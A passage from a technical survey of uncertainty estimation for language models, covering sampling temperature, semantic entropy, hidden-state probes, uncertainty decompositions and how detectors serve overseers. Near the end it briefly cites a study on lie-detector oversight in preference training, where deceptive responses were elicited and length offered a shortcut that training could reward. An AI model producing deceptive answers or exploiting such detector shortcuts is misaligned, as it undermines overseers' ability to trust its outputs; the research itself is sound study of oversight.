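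The success rate p(x) therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings. For example, Xi and colleagues report average within-question AUROCs of about 0.65 for their probe, using answers sampled at T = 0.6 with top-k = 20 and top-p = 0.95. A within-question AUROC is hard to interpret if the temperature isn't reported, because other settings would have produced different wrong answers and a different set of questions with both right and wrong answers.

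Using the same temperature for two models does not make their results comparable. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) gave three models cue words and collected the words each model associated with them, 100 times per cue. The responses of the largest, a Qwen model, barely varied even at T = 2.

### Success rates measured across temperatures

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how p(x) changes with temperature for individual questions. They tested four open models on programming problems, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They used 16 to 38 temperatures, ranging from 0.075 to 4.2, and usually sampled about 1,500 answers per question at each temperature.

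Nearly all the curves had one of two shapes. If the model was right at T = 0, its success rate started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If it was wrong at T = 0, its success rate started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. Some of these peaks were very close to T = 0, typically on easy questions where a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong answer.

Questions A and B follow the same pattern, except that B's success rate never falls again because there are only three possible answers. A real model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and at very high temperatures its text becomes nonsense and almost every answer is wrong. This leaves little variation of either kind to predict.

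The effect of temperature on average accuracy depends on how many questions follow each curve, and training can change those numbers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) compared models on four mathematics benchmarks. A model trained to be more certain of its own outputs became less accurate as the temperature rose, while models trained by reinforcement learning often became more accurate.

### Semantic entropy and agreement

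Detectors that use several samples can involve two temperatures. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) follows the standard set-up for semantic entropy, in which the answer under test is sampled at T = 0.1 and the samples used to measure uncertainty are drawn at T = 1. Changing only the second temperature affects the detector but not the success rate it predicts.

If the sampling temperature is too low, the samples agree even when the model is uncertain. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors much better with random sampling than with deterministic generation, which produces the same answer every time. Too high a temperature makes the samples disagree for reasons unrelated to the question. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) reports both problems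 in tests at temperatures from 0 to 2 on a task that matches table entries to database records.

The best value in between varies, and its effect is often small:

- In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), models had to write calls to software functions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 added up to 0.04, and going higher undid the gain.
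- On TriviaQA with a small Llama model, *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.
- For questions about images, most of the measures in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) did best near T = 1.
- In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 generally reduced the share of questions whose samples all had the same meaning, but it did not consistently improve detection.

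### Answer probabilities

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, varied the sampling temperature of the answers that the detector scored. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 trivia and search questions once at each of seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. The detector was the average log probability of an answer's tokens. Cacioli had predicted that the detector's AUROC would not depend on the temperature.

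The detector's score rose with temperature for every model and dataset, by 0.07 to 0.15 between T = 0.1 and T = 2. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while the model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

Cacioli attributes this to a wider spread of scores, not to better knowledge. A change in the mix of errors, as in question B, could also contribute. This is plausible because, in another of Cacioli's tests, log probability barely separated reference answers from the models' own wrong answers but separated them well from randomly chosen wrong answers. Higher temperatures may produce more errors that resemble the randomly chosen ones, which are easier to detect. Because there was only one answer per question at each temperature, the AUROCs don't indicate whether the improvement was in distinguishing between questions or between individual answers.

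Other scores based on token probabilities were steadier. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested a small Phi model on 500 mathematics problems at temperatures from 0.3 to 1. The best scores had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84 in every run, although scores that averaged over all tokens improved as the temperature rose.

### Probes

Temperature is applied after the model has computed its logits, so it does not change the hidden states for a given text. The state at the end of a question is the same at T = 0 and T = 2, so a probe on that state gives the question the same score at both temperatures, even if the model's success rate is very different.

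A probe trained on answers from T = 0 would score question A near 1 and question B near 0. At T = 1, their success rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the probe would still rank the two questions correctly, but its probabilities would be far too extreme. With longer answers, even the ranking could be wrong, because raising the temperature can lower the success rate on one question and raise it on another.

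A probe on the answer has a different problem, because higher temperatures produce kinds of text that may be missing from its training data. Xi and colleagues sampled responses at T = 1.5 to train their models. Because the distribution of hidden states shifts with temperature, they selected the probe again using responses sampled at that temperature. For Qwen3-14B, the best layer and type of hidden state stayed the same. For Ministral-3-8B, the best choice moved from layer 20 to layer 24 and to a different part of the layer's computation. The best place for a probe can therefore depend on the temperature, but these results don't measure how much accuracy a probe loses if nobody adjusts it.

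Few studies have directly tested probes trained on answers from T = 0 on sampled ones. Most of the evidence comes from repeating an experiment at several temperatures, and the results conflict. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's attention patterns, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect trivia answers at each temperature. All of the probes did better at higher temperatures, and a changing error rate cannot explain this because the data were balanced. In *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), however, every detector did better on reasoning written at T = 0 than on reasoning sampled at T = 0.5. *Token-Guard* (2026), which checks hidden states while the model is writing, also did worse at higher temperatures in a small test.

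Two opposite effects could explain the conflict. A higher temperature makes it harder to predict errors from the question, but it may also produce stranger errors that are easier to recognize. Which effect is larger could differ between short trivia answers and long reasoning. These comparisons pool answers to different questions, so there is little direct evidence on how temperature affects a probe's within-question AUROC.

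### Sampling slips

Some errors happen only because the software drew a less likely token. For example, Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in Hanna-Barbera's cartoons based on *The Addams Family*. At T = 0 the model consistently gave the correct answer, John Astin, but with random sampling it sometimes said Ted Cassidy. Lowering the temperature prevents such sampling slips. When asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, the same model kept answering *The Gangster* instead of *The Kentuckian*. Drawing more samples is unlikely to correct this kind of error.

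The simplest test is to ask the question again at T = 0. If the model then answers correctly, the sampled error was a slip. A wrong answer at T = 0 is harder to interpret, because in many of the curves that Orly and colleagues measured, the success rate starts at zero and rises with temperature. Identifying an error that the model would make at any temperature requires taking many samples at several temperatures and finding a success rate close to zero at all of them. If 1,500 samples at one temperature are all wrong, the success rate there is very probably below 0.2%.

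When an answer is long, a correct result at T = 0 shows that the model can solve the problem, but it doesn't show which token caused a sampled attempt to fail. To test a suspicious token, researchers could cut the failed attempt just before and just after it and sample new continuations from both points. Subhnil and colleagues used a similar method to find where attempts became unrecoverable. A sharp drop in the success rate from the first point to the second would identify the token as the cause.

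The small number of mixed questions in *HACK* suggests that slips are uncommon in short trivia answers at T = 0.5. They could be more common in long reasoning, where the software has thousands of chances to draw an unlikely token. A model that checks its work may recover from some of them, though.

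## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single model

Some wrong answers are unlucky draws from a model that usually gets the question right, and others are guesses. This difference seems to fit an older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a coin toss, would remain even with more knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a forgotten date, and more data could reduce it. A detector that measured the two separately could show whether a model was guessing, but the standard way of separating them needs more than one model.

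### The entropy decomposition

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. If a model gives answer a with probability p(a), the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a). It is 0 when one answer is certain, 1 for two equally likely answers and 2 for four.

Let A be the answer to question x, and let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Many settings of the parameters may fit the training data about equally well, so the standard decomposition averages over them:

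H(A | x) = E_θ[H(A | x, θ)] + I(A; θ | x)

The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The expected entropy on the right is how uncertain the individual models are on average, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. I is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It measures how much the models disagree, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. If training succeeded completely, every model would learn the true distribution, so the models would agree and any remaining entropy would be real randomness.

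Suppose four models predict a fair coin toss and all give heads a probability of 0.5. Each prediction has 1 bit of entropy, as does their average, so the mutual information is zero. Now suppose the four models predict the year of some event, and each is certain of a different year. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is spread evenly over four years and has 2 bits. Both bits are mutual information, and a document that stated the date could remove them.

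Both terms describe the whole distribution of answers to a question, so every answer to it gets the same two values. If the four years are 1911 to 1914 and the event happened in 1912, the decomposition assigns 2 bits of epistemic uncertainty to both 1912 and 1914, so it can't be used to identify which answer is wrong.

This equation holds the question fixed and varies the model. The earlier split of the variance in correctness, into a part between questions and a part within them, has a similar form but varies the question for a single model. A large aleatoric term therefore doesn't mean that a detector could tell a question's right answers from its wrong ones.

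### Why one model is not enough

A deployed language model has one fixed set of parameters θ, so there is no disagreement between parameter values to measure. The mutual information is therefore zero, and the decomposition counts all of the entropy as aleatoric. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* that the model may still have epistemic uncertainty, which a single set of parameters cannot express.

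The entropy that remains can come from very different situations:

| Question and answers | Entropy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Name a suit in a deck of cards: each of the four suits 25% of the time | 2 bits | 1 |
| Name the year: four guesses, 25% each, one of them right | 2 bits | 0.25 |
| Name the year: four guesses, 25% each, all wrong | 2 bits | 0 |
| Name the year: the same wrong year every time | 0 bits | 0 |

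Entropy alone cannot distinguish a model sampling among four valid answers from one sampling among four dates because it hasn't learned the correct one. Entropy also doesn't determine the success rate, so it is an imperfect guide even to the per-question target.

Adding more models may not solve the problem. If four models all spread their probability evenly over the same four years, their distributions are identical, so the mutual information is zero even though none of them can identify the correct date. Language models trained on similar text could easily behave this way.

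Training several large models is also expensive, so Hou and colleagues instead gave ChatGPT five different sets of worked examples and treated the results as five models. They tested this on AmbigQA, a set of search questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. The supposedly aleatoric term should have been higher for the ambiguous questions, but it averaged 0.13 for both groups.

### Semantic entropy

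Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They address another problem with entropy, which is that a model can express one answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so ordinary entropy counts them as disagreement. Their method has three steps:

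1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by another language model. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, after adjusting for length, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals.

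A simpler version replaces the probabilities with the share of answers in each group, and it performs about as well. For the ten City of Culture answers (seven Glasgow, two York and one Edinburgh), it gives

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.16 bits.

If three of the seven correct answers had been worded "It was Glasgow", the entropy over exact wordings would have been 1.85 bits, but semantic entropy would still have been 1.16 bits.

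Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five datasets. Its average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. They graded one low-temperature answer per question, so these results concern differences between questions.

The method targets what the paper calls confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of the paper's examples, a model sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. According to the paper, the method is not suited to errors that a model makes consistently.

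Semantic entropy works as an error detector because most benchmark questions have one accepted answer, so disagreement between samples usually means the model is guessing. This is less true of Natural Questions, where 56% of the test questions are ambiguous, according to a count cited in *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025). Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. When a Llama model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

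Farquhar and colleagues adapted the method for longer texts, which brought it closer to the per-sample target. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score came from the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. Two biographies of the same person can therefore get different scores if they make different claims. Each score still measures how uncertain the model is about a question, but the questions depend on the particular text.

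### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single pass. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from the model's temperature-zero answer and computed semantic entropy from ten further samples. They labelled each question's entropy as high or low, choosing the cut-off that kept the values in each group closest to the group's average. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. Training needs no correct answers, because semantic entropy doesn't depend on them.

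Some of these probes use the hidden state at the end of the question, and others use the hidden state at the end of the answer. Both predict a per-question label, which is the same whichever answer the model gives. AUROCs for predicting high entropy were between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of the answer, and only slightly lower at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

Some of this performance came from a shortcut. Many questions in the biomedical dataset BioASQ have yes-or-no answers, which limits how much the samples can differ in meaning. Kossen and colleagues think a probe could do well on BioASQ just by recognizing these questions.

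Another test suggests that the probes also respond to what the model can answer. Adding a passage containing the answer to each trivia question raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues then used the probes to predict errors. On the datasets used for training, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness labels. On new datasets, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, although they did not match semantic entropy computed from samples. The researchers suggest that entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts and imperfect grading. A probe trained on correctness may also learn which subjects are hard in one dataset, which doesn't help on another.

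### Clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues proposed keeping the model fixed and varying the question. In their method, a language model writes several clarifications of an ambiguous question, and the model under study answers each clarified version. If C is the clarification, the entropy splits into

H(A | x) = I(A; C | x) + E_C[H(A | x, C)]

The form is the same as before, but the labels are swapped. The mutual information now measures disagreement between clarified versions, which indicates ambiguity and so aleatoric uncertainty. Hou and colleagues use the expected entropy, which remains after clarification, to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

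In one of their examples, the question is what the lowest number on the FM dial is, and the answer depends on the country. Suppose two countries are equally likely and the model gives a different number for each with probability 1. The total entropy is 1 bit, all of it mutual information. If the model instead gave each of the two numbers half the time, whichever country the question named, the entropy would still be 1 bit after clarification.

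GPT-3.5 answered 200 AmbigQA questions, and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. The mutual information detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. Replacing GPT-4's clarifications with the dataset's own raised the mutual information's AUROC to 0.898, so the main difficulty seems to be finding the right interpretations of a question.

The method is less successful at isolating missing knowledge. Vashurin and colleagues point out that an outcome can be random even when the question is clear. Clarifying a question about a fair coin toss cannot remove its 1 bit of entropy, so the method would count that bit as epistemic. It would also count the 2 bits in the playing-card question as epistemic. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation assumes ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

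Vashurin and colleagues therefore use several models as well as several clarifications, and split the entropy into three terms. Specification uncertainty is the disagreement between clarified versions of the question. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between models. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy that remains when the model and the clarified question are both fixed. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROCs for three groups of models on AmbigQA. Vashurin and colleagues measured error detection only on the clear questions.

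| Score | Detecting ambiguous questions | Detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.602–0.668 | 0.528–0.723 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.507–0.535 | 0.720–0.810 |
| Epistemic | 0.440–0.546 | 0.543–0.683 |
| Standard aleatoric term, without clarifications | 0.486–0.507 | 0.751–0.844 |

The specification term predicted ambiguity best, but separating it out did not help predict errors, since the standard aleatoric term did better than any of the three new terms. The residual aleatoric term predicted errors on clear questions better than the epistemic term did, even though each of these questions has one accepted answer and errors on them should come mostly from missing knowledge. One would expect this result if each model spreads its samples over several answers when it doesn't know the right one, as in the example of models that all guess among the same four years.

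### Putting an earlier answer in the prompt

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes another way to use a single model, called iterated prompting. The method samples an answer, adds it to the prompt and asks the question again. It assumes that a question's correct answers are independent, so seeing one should not change the probability of the next. If the model's second answer depends on its first, the model's distribution must differ from the true one.

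The mutual information between the two answers measures this dependence. It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's joint distribution and any distribution in which the two answers are independent. If the true answers are independent, it is therefore a lower bound on the divergence between the model's joint distribution and the true one. This means the method can reveal an error in the model's distribution without using the correct answer.

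Suppose a model guesses evenly among four years, but when one of those years is in the prompt, it repeats that year 85% of the time and gives each of the others 5% of the time. The entropy of its answer falls from 2 bits to 0.85, so the mutual information is 1.15 bits. If a model naming card suits still gives each suit 25% of the time, whichever suit is in the prompt, the mutual information is zero. The method therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same entropy when the model answers only once.

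But the mutual information depends on how the model responds to the longer prompt. An earlier answer of "hearts" could make the prompt look like a request for a different suit. If the model then divided its answers evenly among the other three, the mutual information would be 0.42 bits, even though the model knew all four suits. A model that gives the same wrong year regardless of the prompt would score zero. The mutual information also gives one score per question, so it doesn't show which of the four years is right.

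### Gradient norms

A method from 2026 estimates how much other plausible models would disagree by examining one model's sensitivity to small changes in its parameters. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, start from a decomposition that uses variance instead of entropy. If p is the probability that a model gives a particular answer, the variance in whether it does so is

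E_θ[p(1 − p)] + Var_θ(p)

The expected value of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part, and the variance of p across parameter settings is the epistemic part. The latter would normally require many models. But for small changes in the parameters, the change in p is approximately the gradient g multiplied by the changes, where g lists how fast p responds to each parameter. This gives

Var_θ(p) ≈ gᵀΣg

where Σ describes how the plausible parameter settings vary. Estimating Σ properly requires the training data, which is rarely available for language models. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all parameters vary independently and by the same amount, so the estimate becomes proportional to ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient. They need one forward and one backward pass through the model, and they estimate the aleatoric part from the model's own p(1 − p).

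The equal-variation assumption is a large simplification. The researchers could compute the epistemic part more directly on small classification problems, where its rank correlation with the gradient estimate ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. They then tested four language models on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The table gives average AUROCs for predicting correct answers.

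| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both estimates | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The epistemic estimate alone was close to chance on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be as certain of wrong facts as of right ones, whereas TruthfulQA produces more conflict within the model by setting a popular answer against a true one. Semantic entropy did far worse here than in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, so the comparison with other methods needs some caution. The gradient estimates can't be compared between models, because the amount by which parameters vary is unknown and may differ for each model. A classifier trained on the estimates from three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth.

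Unlike the entropy terms, these estimates can differ between answers to the same question, but they don't necessarily rank those answers well. If a model can give only two one-token answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, both have the same aleatoric estimate, p(1 − p). Their gradients have the same length and opposite directions, so their epistemic estimates are equal too. The method would then have a within-question AUROC of 0.5, however well it separated hard questions from easy ones.

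A follow-up study, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026), computed similar estimates at each token of written reasoning. A classifier based on how these estimates changed during the reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five small models. On mathematics problems, its AUROC reached up to 0.801 after only 300 tokens. The study used one temperature-zero attempt per question, so this early signal could mostly reflect question difficulty, as it did in the experiments with token certainty.

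### The case against the split

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about what the two terms mean, so better estimates would not be enough. For example, suppose that a coin is known to have either two heads or two tails. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, since one model predicts heads with certainty and the other tails, but it is close to its minimum if it reflects how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. Under another common definition, it depends on the amount of training data for similar cases.

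Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. A straight line fitted to curved data makes errors that are aleatoric by one definition, because no amount of data will remove them, but not by another, because a curved model would.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison of many methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The two also performed about equally well at tasks usually assigned to only one of them, such as recognizing unfamiliar inputs or predicting where human labellers would disagree.

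The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear in conversation. A user might ask when the first Harry Potter film was released, which depends on the country. The chatbot's uncertainty is aleatoric if it must answer immediately, but reducible, and therefore epistemic, if it can first ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend studying how chatbots detect missing information, ask for it and explain any remaining doubt.

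They accept that the terms remain useful for some tasks, such as choosing training examples, if researchers define them. The experiments with clarifications also show that ambiguity can be at least partly separated from other reasons for disagreement. The criticism therefore applies more to the two labels than to the attempt to find out why a model's answers vary.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose sorting uncertainty by its source: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the sampling procedure. They consider the traditional split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too coarse to show developers which source is responsible for the uncertainty in an answer.

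### Input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness

Taparia and colleagues propose three sources that correspond to different remedies. Input ambiguity calls for a clarifying question, a knowledge gap for looking the fact up, and decoding randomness for different sampling settings. They measure each source by varying one thing and computing the semantic entropy of the answers:

- For input ambiguity, they reword the question five ways and take the temperature-zero answer to each version.
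- For knowledge gaps, they fine-tune five copies of the model with different random seeds and take one temperature-zero answer from each.
- For decoding randomness, they sample five answers from the same model to the same question.

The three scores don't add up to a total, and the sources of uncertainty can affect one another. For instance, an ambiguous question can also make sampled answers more varied. The table shows how well each score predicted errors.

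| Model and dataset | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 27B, GSM8K | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, where missing knowledge should matter most, the score for knowledge gaps was no better than chance. The five copies came from the same original model, so they probably lacked the same facts and may have made the same mistakes. The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, which is a poor test for mathematics.

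The score for input ambiguity may also reflect a model's lack of knowledge. Rewording preserves a question's meaning, so a model could answer every version of the ambiguous FM question for the same country and score zero. A model that doesn't know the answer to a clear question might guess differently with each rewording and score high. Clarifications test ambiguity better because they change what the question asks.

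### How the three sources relate to the two targets

Input ambiguity is a property of the question. It lowers the success rate when the user wants only one of the possible readings and the model sometimes answers another. A per-question detector can learn to recognize ambiguous questions. A per-sample detector could identify which country an answer about the FM dial refers to, but not whether the user meant that country, because neither the question nor the answer contains that information.

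A knowledge gap also mainly concerns the per-question target. When a model guesses evenly among four years and one is right, its success rate is 0.25. The question is mixed, but if the model has no information favouring the right year, a detector can't use its hidden states to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to show that this condition doesn't always hold, since a model may have stored an answer that it rarely or never gives.

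Decoding randomness comes closest to the per-sample target. Suppose a model gives the right year 75% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time because of the sampling settings. The variance in correctness is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, the same as for the guesser with a success rate of 0.25. But here the model's probabilities favour the right answer, so even a simple score such as answer frequency can identify the wrong one. Semantic entropy can only indicate that wrong answers are possible on this question.

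## What each target is useful for in oversight

An overseer makes some decisions before the model answers, such as whether to let it try a question. These depend on how often the model would succeed. To accept or reject an answer, or compare it with another, the overseer needs information about that particular answer.

| Decision | What the overseer needs to estimate | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question or decline | The model's success rate | Per-question |
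| Send the question to another model | Each model's success rate | Per-question |
| Retrieve documents first | The success rate with and without them | Per-question |
| Set the number of samples | The success rate | Per-question |
| Choose among several answers | Which answer is most likely correct | Per-sample |
| Send one answer to a reviewer | Whether this answer is wrong | Per-sample |
| Reward one answer over another in training | Which answer is better | Per-sample |
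| Block one action by an agent | Whether this action is misconduct | Per-sample, applied to actions |

### Declining to answer

In the population described earlier, the success rate is 0.95 for 45% of questions, 0.05 for another 45% and 0.5 for the remaining 10%. A model that answers everything is right half the time. If it answers only the easy questions, its accuracy rises to 95%, at a coverage (the share of questions answered) of 45%. If it also answers the middle group, its accuracy is 87% at 55% coverage. These gains in accuracy require no information about any particular answer.

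Per-sample information would still help. A perfect per-sample detector would accept exactly the correct answers, reaching 100% accuracy at 50% coverage. An overseer who knew only the success rates could reach 90.5% at that coverage by accepting answers to the easy questions and half of those to the middle group.

Kirin tested abstention on 614 answers to 201 logic questions, using a probe on the hidden states from the reasoning before the final-answer line. The baseline used only the length of the text, the token probabilities and whether the answer hit the token limit. At 70% coverage, meaning that 70% of answers were accepted, the accepted answers were 92.6% accurate with the probe and 88.4% accurate with the baseline. The probe therefore accepted about 32 wrong answers, compared with about 50 for the baseline. At 95% coverage the difference was within noise.

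The gain doesn't show which target the probe predicted, because declining the hardest questions and declining the worst answers both raise accuracy. In a later check, Kirin added each question's proof depth and prompt length to the baseline. The probe still improved the AUROC by 0.106 on the full set of 680 questions, but by 0.032 on 599 new ones, and the interval for the new questions included zero. The source of the gain matters little to an overseer who only wants accepted answers to be right more often, as long as the mix of questions stays the same.

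### Routing and extra computation

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which model should answer each question. For model i, a probe estimates p̂ᵢ(x), the probability that a majority vote over five of the model's answers will be correct. The router picks the model with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ(x) − λcᵢ

where cᵢ is the model's average cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The pool contained two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives results for 5,000 MATH problems. The router's costs include passing each prompt through every model once to read the hidden states.

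| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort for every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router with perfect knowledge of which models succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the strongest setting's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. Medium effort alone, which needs no probe, costs slightly less than the router and is only 0.7 points less accurate. The researchers also tried many values of λ on the test problems, but someone deploying the router would have to choose one in advance.

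On the 2025 AIME competition, the router matched the best accuracy, 93.3%, at 37% lower cost. The competition had only 30 problems, and the strongest setting failed two of them. On GSM8K, using a small Qwen mathematics model for every problem gave 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, while the router cost $0.47 to match that accuracy.

Routing based on the prompt is cheap compared with sampling answers first. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled five answers from every model and routed by how well the answers agreed, which achieved 92.4% accuracy on MATH but cost $77.88.

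One model's success rate is not enough for these decisions. Suppose a model's success rate, p(x), is 0.2 on each of two questions, and a retrieved document would raise it to 0.9 on one and leave it unchanged on the other. Retrieval is worthwhile only for the first question, even though p(x) is the same for both. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer of a model that acts over many steps needs to know both how likely failure is and whether intervening now would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage.

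In an experiment by Kirin, the Ouro model solved 38% of 50 test questions with one pass through its layers and 84% with two. A probe on the prompt predicted how many passes each question needed, and passes were assigned accordingly. This allocation did not beat the 95th percentile of random assignments with the same mix of passes at any of 19 compute budgets, so the probe did not reliably identify which questions needed more computation.

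The success rate is more directly useful for setting the number of samples when the answers can be checked, for example by running a program's tests. Reaching a 90% chance of at least one correct answer takes one sample if the success rate is 0.95, four if it is 0.5 and 45 if it is 0.05. Without a checker, more samples may only repeat the same wrong answer. Early token certainty, which carries per-question information, has already been used to allocate samples for majority voting.

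### Choosing among answers

Let w be a detector's within-question AUROC, and sample two answers to a question with p = 0.5. Both are correct a quarter of the time, both are wrong a quarter of the time, and otherwise the detector picks the correct one with probability w. The accuracy of the chosen answer is therefore 0.25 + 0.5w:

| Within-question AUROC | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
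| 0.5 (per-question score only) | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.75 |

For any success rate p, choosing between two samples improves on a single answer by (2w − 1) · p(1 − p). If w is the same for every question, the average gain is 2w − 1 times the within-question variance, and that variance is about 0.068 in the population above. A detector with w = 0.65 would raise overall accuracy from 50% to 52%, and a perfect one would raise it to 57%. Answering only the easy questions raises accuracy on the answered questions much more, but leaves 55% of questions unanswered.

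Kirin sampled six answers to each of 180 hard logic questions, used a probe to keep two after 80 tokens, and used the probe again to choose between those two once they were complete. The chosen answer was correct for 45.6% of questions. Completing three answers and letting the same probe choose gave 40.6%, but the interval for the difference included zero, running from −2.2 to +12.2 points. At least one of the six answers was correct for 83.3% of questions, so this method missed most of the possible gain.

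### Rewarding one answer over another

Reinforcement learning for language models often samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average score from each answer's score, and makes the answers that scored above average more likely. If a detector gives 0.7 to all ten City of Culture answers, every score becomes zero, and training favors neither Glasgow nor York. Preference training compares two answers to one prompt and uses only the difference between their scores, so a detector that scores both the same provides no signal there either.

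The data for such training must therefore contain good and bad answers to the same prompt. For *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), researchers sampled responses to each prompt until they had one truthful and one deceptive response, retrying up to ten times and discarding prompts that still lacked a pair. They generated only 27% to 29% of the deceptive responses without an explicit instruction to deceive.

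Pairing removes differences between prompts but leaves other shortcuts. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the deceptive responses averaged 242 tokens and the truthful ones 291. A detector could rank many pairs correctly by rating the longer response as more truthful, and training a model against it would then reward longer responses.

Teaching a model to state its confidence is a different task, for which question-level labels worked better in the experiments of Xi and colleagues.

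### Flagging answers for review

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions once. Its success rate is 0.98 on 900 of them and 0.6 on the other 100, so it makes about 18 errors on the easy questions and 40 on the hard ones. A detector that uses the exact success rates flags all 100 answers to the hard questions. Of the answers sent to reviewers, 60 are correct, and the reviewers never see the 18 errors on easy questions, which are nearly a third of all errors. The detector's pooled AUROC is 0.81, and neither problem can be identified from that figure.

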